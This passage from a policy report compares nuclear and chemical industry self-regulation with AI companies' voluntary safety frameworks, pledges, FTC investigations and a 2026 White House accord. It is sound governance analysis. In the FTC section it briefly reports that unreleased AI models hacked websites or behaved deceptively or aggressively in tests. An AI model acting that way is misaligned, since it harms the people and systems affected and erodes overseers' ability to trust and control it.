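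*Changing Business as Usual* treats the case as the moment INPO proved its power. The case also shows how slow peer pressure can be, since more than three years passed between the first reports and the change of management, and it took a federal order to close the plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### How much safer nuclear power became

American reactors have run far more reliably since INPO began. Taylor and Wolak report that reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and according to *Changing Business as Usual*, collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. But INPO's chapter in the NRC report records a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and says the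 industry is struggling to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no American non-members for comparison. The NRC also regulated the plants throughout, and operators were gaining experience running them. Output mostly measures how reliably a plant runs, which is related to safety but not the same.

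The absence of another meltdown is not conclusive either. Roughly 100 reactors running for 45 years make about 4,500 reactor-years. If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years nationwide, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be 5 per cent.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted INPO for not inspecting some plants sceptically enough and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Because INPO keeps its grades secret, outsiders can't check whether they are too lenient.

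Utilities may put up with INPO partly because it saves them money. In Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, an INPO executive says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's annual budget is about $110 million, an average of $5 million for each of its 22 members. A typical member would therefore recover its dues by avoiding one shutdown every two years, although it would also have to pay for the improvements INPO demanded.

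### Responsible Care and its velvet glove

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that the codes specified practices rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. A company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

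Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limited its ability to punish companies.

King and Lenox warned that companies with poor records might join to hide among better ones, or that members might adopt the codes on paper and do little else. But embarrassment before their peers, new professional norms and shared technical advice might improve companies' behaviour even without penalties.

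### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used an official register of toxic emissions and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

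The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They were also dirtier than others in their line of business. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the industry as a whole improved faster, but members improved no faster than before.

A stricter test compared each company with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between companies. The effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This test relies on companies that joined or left after the programme began, and membership in the sample rose only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care slowed improvement, and more confident that the programme did not speed it up. They also noted that members might have reported their emissions more fully than non-members,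 which would make members look dirtier at the start.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They wanted to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join the programme. If companies with persistent pollution problems are more likely to join, members will look bad even if the programme reduces their pollution.

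Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's solution was to look at a company's other plants. If regulators are pressing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution there. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a better estimate of the programme's effect. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. This is open to doubt, although their statistical checks were designed to detect such problems.

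In an earlier version of the paper, covering 2,735 plants, membership did not reduce a plant's pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent compared with similar non-members. The average for all plants was falling by about 6 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly a year's average decline.

These results do not apply to every voluntary scheme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial dispute among researchers, some of whom find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others useless or harmful. Responsible Care itself seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar approach on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely.

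The difference makes sense if companies respond to what they stand to lose. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. In a presentation of the accident research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A voluntary code may therefore work better against dangers that already threaten its members' profits.

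By 2002, the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. From 2005, every member also needed independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at members' and non-members' facilities before and after the certification requirement, using a sample of 1,460 facilities owned by 956 companies from 1995 to 2010. The effect of certification is hard to isolate because the new management system and security programme were introduced within a few years of it, and any of the three could have affected accidents.

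### What separated the two schemes

Before the reforms, Responsible Care differed from INPO in almost every respect that affects enforcement:

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every nuclear utility, 26 in 2010 | About 180 companies, a minority of the industry by number |
| Checking | Visiting inspectors about every two years | Annual self-assessment |
| Standard | How well the plant performs | Which management practices the company has adopted |
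| Who sees the results | Rival chief executives and the insurer | The trade association |
| Penalties in use | Higher premiums, pressure on boards, referral to the regulator | Informal pressure from other members |

The table omits shared damage from accidents because it affected both industries. Polls in the 1980s showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and companies that had nothing to do with Bhopal suffered along with Union Carbide. This shared damage persuaded companies to create Responsible Care, but it did not make members cut pollution faster than non-members.

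Both industries also had federal regulators. INPO could bring the NRC into a dispute, as it did at Peach Bottom, but a chemical company could neglect the Responsible Care codes without breaking the law. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside checks.

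*Changing Business as Usual* gives two more examples of what can happen without that threat. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It abandoned the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and the SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities managed their coal ash under a voluntary plan after political opposition blocked regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. These cases were chosen as warnings, so they don't show how often voluntary schemes fail.

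A more serious weakness in the comparison between INPO and Responsible Care is that they are judged differently. People usually judge INPO by the trend in its industry, but researchers compared Responsible Care's members with companies that had stayed out. Responsible Care would also have looked like a success if judged by its industry's trend, because the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Nobody can compare INPO's members with companies that stayed out. The differences in the table also occurred together, so two cases cannot show which of them mattered most.

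### How far the lesson applies to AI

Like nuclear utilities, AI developers are few enough to watch one another, which helps self-regulation. But AI developers have much more to gain from being first. A utility gained little by bringing a reactor into service before another did, and regulators limited its earnings. INPO's penalties therefore had to outweigh only the cost of precautions, some of which paid for themselves. In the pledge model, even a fine that a company is certain to pay has to reach a sixth of the prize for winning the race. Higher insurance premiums and embarrassment at a meeting are unlikely to come close, which is also a problem for the self-regulatory organisation that Worley proposed.

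INPO has survived even though some American utilities now compete to sell electricity, and those utilities still share safety information. But they compete on the price of a product they all already know how to make, and none of them expects to capture the whole market by moving first.

Nuclear technology was also mature. When the oil spill commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, it noted that nuclear plants stand on fixed sites and use a few known designs, while drilling technology keeps changing. The head of the agency overseeing offshore drilling warned that companies might resist inspections that exposed trade secrets. Oil executives also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not lead to claims under competition law. AI developers have the same reasons for caution. INPO sends one utility's engineers to inspect another's plant, but a lab would be reluctant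 to show a rival how it trains its models. These concerns matter for the White House accord of September 2026, which relies on companies to police one another.

Failures are easier to define in a nuclear power station than in an AI lab. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and the industry has decades of data on what is normal. An AI inspectorate would have no equivalent measure of how close a model came to causing a catastrophe, so it might have to settle for checking whether a lab has the right procedures, as Responsible Care did.

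As with nuclear operators, a serious accident at one AI lab could bring restrictions on all of them. This gives each lab a good reason to want its rivals inspected, but labs in Gan's model race even though they share the danger. Chemical companies were in a similar position.

AI companies may also be less threatened by each other's mistakes than nuclear utilities were. If Taylor and Wolak's argument about banks also applies to AI, governments that come to regard AI as essential will be less willing to shut down the whole industry after one company's mistake. Even the utilities, which could lose everything, did not organise to regulate themselves until after an accident.

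INPO now faces conditions closer to those of an AI race. In 2025 and 2026 the US Department of Energy backed start-ups developing new kinds of reactor, and the president set a goal of having reactors running by 4 July 2026. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in the programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape because they haven't yet experienced its benefits.

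These companies may still join once they have plants to run and need insurance. INPO also said it was in contact with most of the leading companies outside the programme. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning to reduce inspections at power plants, and its chair defended the plan by citing the industry's own strong safety culture. That argument is weak when applied to companies that have never run a reactor and don't belong to INPO.

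## AI companies' own safety frameworks and public pledges

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release and guard them against theft. Like the first members of Responsible Care, they faced no inspectors and no penalties. Over the next three years, they and other companies turned such promises into detailed written policies. Several later withdrew or weakened the most demanding parts, and some cited their competitors as the reason.

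### From the White House to Seoul

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to let outsiders report flaws. The other commitments were to label AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

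Eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, when the White House called them "an important bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments remained after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

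The White House list did not set a level of danger at which a company should hold a model back. Anthropic tried to fill this gap in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months".

Governments then asked for such frameworks directly. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published a framework 18 months later, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai).

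### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then promises about models that don't exist yet. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The company describes a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
2. It tests its models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
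3. If a model has reached it, the company applies safeguards that it chose in advance. Some protect the weights from theft, and others, such as filters on questions and answers, prevent misuse.
4. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company stops training the model or delays its release until they are.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that a company should first state the probability and severity of harm it will accept. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether its thresholds and safeguards are strict enough, or notice when the company relaxes them.

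The second step has proved harder than Anthropic expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

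Testing also takes time away from other work. In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed its schedule for comprehensive assessments, which had been every three months. It would now repeat them after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which measures the computing power used to train a model and adjusts for better training methods.

Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. One threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements that Anthropic made about this threshold in November 2026. In the document released with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. In a securities filing the next day, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, based on its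 overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously here by acting before a model clearly qualified. A company under more commercial pressure could use the same discretion to wait until one did.

### The race to the top

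Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. He calls this the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in recruitment. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

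If Amodei is right, a company that skips a visible precaution saves money but loses recruits and customers, so it has less incentive to skip it. He accepts that a race to the bottom is also "very real". He also acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's position, since a leading company has more influence over its rivals' practices but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

Amodei's account is hard to check, and he has an obvious interest in it. The spread of frameworks offers some independent support, since twelve companies had published one by December 2025, a little over two years after the first. Anthropic says some companies have also introduced filters against biological weapons similar to its own.

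Companies may have adopted frameworks in response to governments as much as in imitation of each other. The White House obtained its commitments before Anthropic published its policy, and the Seoul summit commitments followed eight months after the policy. The European Union and California then passed laws that refer to frameworks. The dates alone don't show how much each influence mattered.

Some companies did not follow. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai, which had promised one at Seoul under its old name, Zhipu.ai. These Chinese companies probably compete less with Anthropic for staff, so we would expect a weaker effect on them if Amodei's argument is right. They also face different regulators, which could also explain the lack of published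 frameworks.

Even if the race to the top works as Amodei describes, it rewards companies only for what recruits, customers and journalists can see. This favors published policies, which are easy to see and fairly cheap, over protection against theft, which is expensive and whose details a company has good reasons to keep secret.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Researchers have since graded the White House commitments, the frameworks that followed Seoul, and the companies' safety practices more generally:

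| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 16 signatories of the White House commitments | 12 published frameworks | Safety practices of 9 companies |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | Seven experts' grades, informed by 37 indicators |
| Evidence | Companies' public documents to the end of 2024 | The frameworks' text | Public material and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 |
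| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 53% (average) | 18% (median) | D− (median) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 short passages and turned each passage into a question. The commitment to research on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company scored a point if its public documents showed it had done what the passage described.

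The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60 per cent. Apple came last, partly because it had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff.

Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. One would expect such scores if companies neglect precautions that nobody can see. But a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also score zero, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues note that companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments.

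A high score is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI would surely have done some safety research without a promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would make it easier to judge whether the commitment had any effect.

The frameworks' scores are much lower, mainly because Stelling and colleagues took their standards from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. On the risk of losing control of an AI system, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

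A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, which includes internal audits and having a senior executive responsible for risk. There, the best practices together would have earned 75 per cent, while the median was 20. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits. Other industries have used such checks for decades, so a lack of scientific knowledge can't explain their absence. More likely, the companies hadn't got round to them or didn't want their own staff to be able to delay a release.

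Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks, and a company could behave better or worse than it had written. Their most relevant finding for enforcement is that many promises are too vague to break. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is the newest and broadest of the three assessments. Its panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for planning for catastrophic risks from much more advanced AI was a D+. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so the company could complete the first two steps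 of a framework and still release the model.

OpenAI and xAI fell and Meta rose compared with the previous edition, from winter 2025. The grades depend on the judgement of panel members, who could weigh the indicators as they liked. Companies score higher on one indicator if they answer the institute's own survey. Still, in all three assessments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were well above most competitors or led in important areas.

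These assessments measure how closely companies' documents and practices match a standard, not how much the promises reduced the danger. Unlike the studies of Responsible Care, none of them compares companies that made promises with similar companies that didn't.

### How competition changed the promises

The most demanding promise in Anthropic's first policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

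Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

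Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

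In its post, Anthropic also attributed the change to ambiguous tests, which had made it difficult to persuade others that a threshold mattered, and to the American government's shift in attention to competitiveness and growth. It added that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more advanced models. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

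These reasons are serious, but the timing still fits the theory of the race. Anthropic says it applied its existing safeguards at reasonable cost. It kept the promise while doing so was affordable, and withdrew it before the more expensive levels took effect. It also says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead.

An appendix replaces the old promise with a description of what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

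| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
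| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles what the leader does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which is to pause until its rival or safety research catches up. The second is close to the pledge in Han and colleagues' model, where a company is careful if its rival has agreed to be careful too. The third puts the race to the top in writing, but only for improvements that burden Anthropic no more than its competitor.

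None of the three promises covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether any rival is, so the appendix does not require any delay in that situation. This may also be the most likely situation, because the second promise depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting such evidence about each, it has only a 41 per cent chance of getting it about all four. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

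A conditional promise is sensible for a single lab, but if every lab makes one, each may wait for proof that the others are careful. Better evidence would help, and one way to provide it is through embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee.

The policy also allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger its models add to what other companies' models already pose. But every lab can make this argument at once, so five labs could each decide that they add little to the danger from the other four while the total remains unacceptable. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The report must also acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms.

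The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' approval. Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's Dario Amodei, has suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

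Stelling and colleagues identified a related problem in 2025, when several companies' frameworks already measured risk relative to competitors. If these frameworks let each company take as much risk as its riskiest rival, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them without any company breaking its own rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments put a durable alternative in place.

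Critics disagreed about how badly Anthropic had behaved. In an online discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic had given up on hard commitments, but that withdrawing them openly was better than breaking them silently.

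Anthropic's reputation seems to have suffered little. Three months after it dropped the pledge, the institute's panel still gave its framework the best grade, a B−, and its overall grade had not changed since the winter. A company's rank depends on how it compares with its rivals, so a leader can weaken its promises and remain first, particularly if the others are weakening theirs too.

A company that has dropped a pledge may still make sacrifices for safety. The institute's report notes that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted military use of its model. In November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But rivals cannot rely on such decisions in advance, whereas they can rely on a pledge if they believe the company will keep it even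 when doing so is expensive.

The new policy relies more on publicity. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, have outside experts review it. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 the company completed one of these goals, an internal system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Missing one would embarrass the company but would not stop a release.

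Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions of the policy by July 2026. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix on competitors. Marchant claimed frequent revision as an advantage of soft law, but it also makes a promise less useful to anyone planning around it.

### When a pledge becomes a deceptive claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broad mandate against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (FTC, 2026). A company that tells customers it tests every model and then skips the tests may therefore be breaking the law, even if no statute requires the tests.

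An earlier inquiry shows how the FTC collects evidence for such a case. According to *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, an article by the law firm FKKS, the agency asked OpenAI for all its advertisements and public statements about what its products could do and how accurate they were. It also asked for what OpenAI had told the public about risks and any research on how consumers understood its products. Investigators can use these documents to compare a company's claims with its conduct and with what its customers believed.

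In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened a wider investigation of AI companies. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the investigation became public on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands concerned potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

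Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each of the FTC's demands ran to more than 50 pages. Citing a person familiar with the inquiry, Curi wrote that the agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. Curi (2026) later reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify.

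The FTC uses a demand for documents to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. The demand is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and the investigation could end without a case. The FTC has not publicly identified a false statement by either company. The reported list of requested documents doesn't mention safety frameworks by name, although documents about safeguards could well include them.

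On the same day that the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The alleged harm is to the chatbot's own users. The same laws would be harder to apply to a promise to pause training, because most customers probably never read a safety framework, and the people it is meant to protect may not be customers.

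Deception law is also better suited to false statements than to abandoned pledges. A company that secretly ignored its framework would be taking a legal risk, but one that announced a weaker framework before acting on it, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would be much harder to accuse of deception. The law can therefore encourage companies to be honest about their precautions without encouraging them to keep taking them.

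Penalties could still affect the race. Anthropic has warned investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list many unlikely dangers in such warnings, but if the FTC did require a redesign, it might matter more than a fine because it would slow the company down, as the sanctions do in Han and colleagues' model.

Companies can promise little without breaking laws against deception, but California, New York and Illinois have tried to limit this by requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

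## The White House accord of September 2026

While some states passed laws for frontier developers, the federal government continued to seek voluntary commitments from the companies. President Trump opposed binding rules, but in 2026 his administration began to favor some oversight of the most capable models. In June he set up a voluntary federal review of unreleased models, and on 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls, but neither measure carries a penalty.

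### A review that companies can decline

According to the accounting firm EY, the administration had already announced on 5 May that several leading developers would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to models before release. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

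Reports differ on what he rejected. The Next Web says the draft contained a mandatory 90-day review, while Fortune describes it as a voluntary collaboration. On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. As Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describe the order, the review works like this:

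1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
2. The developer can give federal agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government. Early access is meant to help strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
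4. General release follows.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that hands over a model a week before giving it to its partners is still taking part. Because the tests concern cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous mainly for its biological capabilities might not qualify.

The order also contains the ban on licensing, a clause under which nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The clause only stops agencies from using the order as a basis for licences, and Congress could still require them by statute. Until it does, a developer can decline the review, or take part and release the model whatever the reviewers find.

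A developer gives up fairly little by taking part. If a lab waited a month and its rivals did not, it would lose about a twentieth of the 18-month race in Gan's model. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the lab could train its next model while the government examined the current one. The law firm Steptoe also expects some rewards for taking part, such as less scrutiny from regulators and faster government purchasing, though agencies may not provide them.

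Software companies liked the order. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, welcomed its "voluntary and phased approach" (TechTarget). Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it an important step but added that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was glad that the review was voluntary, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he worried about how vaguely the order described the choice of models and trusted partners. Being chosen as a partner has commercial value, because a business that gets a new model early can use it before its competitors can.

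Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Smaller labs complained that its terms were private. Unlike the four companies, a lab that can't read the terms can't work out what joining would require of it.

The case for keeping the threshold itself secret is stronger, since a developer that knew the tests could tune a model to score just below it. But secrecy also weakens public criticism, the only sanction a voluntary review has. Outsiders have no grounds to criticize a company for skipping the review if they can't tell whether its model met the threshold.

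### The four layers

Trump published the September accord as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its text calls it a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost all of the accord's text. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the White House commitments of 2023, are not among the six signatories.

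| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking other systems | How dangerous a model must be before the company acts |
| Internal checks | A team within the company | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
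| External checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | Who counts as independent, how much access they get and who sees the findings besides the board |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | How often it hears from them and what it must do if a problem persists |

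On paper, this addresses a real weakness, because most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audits. A company starting from nothing would have to change a lot to put all four layers in place.

The second layer might have helped at OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. An internal team would have needed the power to delay the tests, but the accord says only that companies should "empower" such a team.

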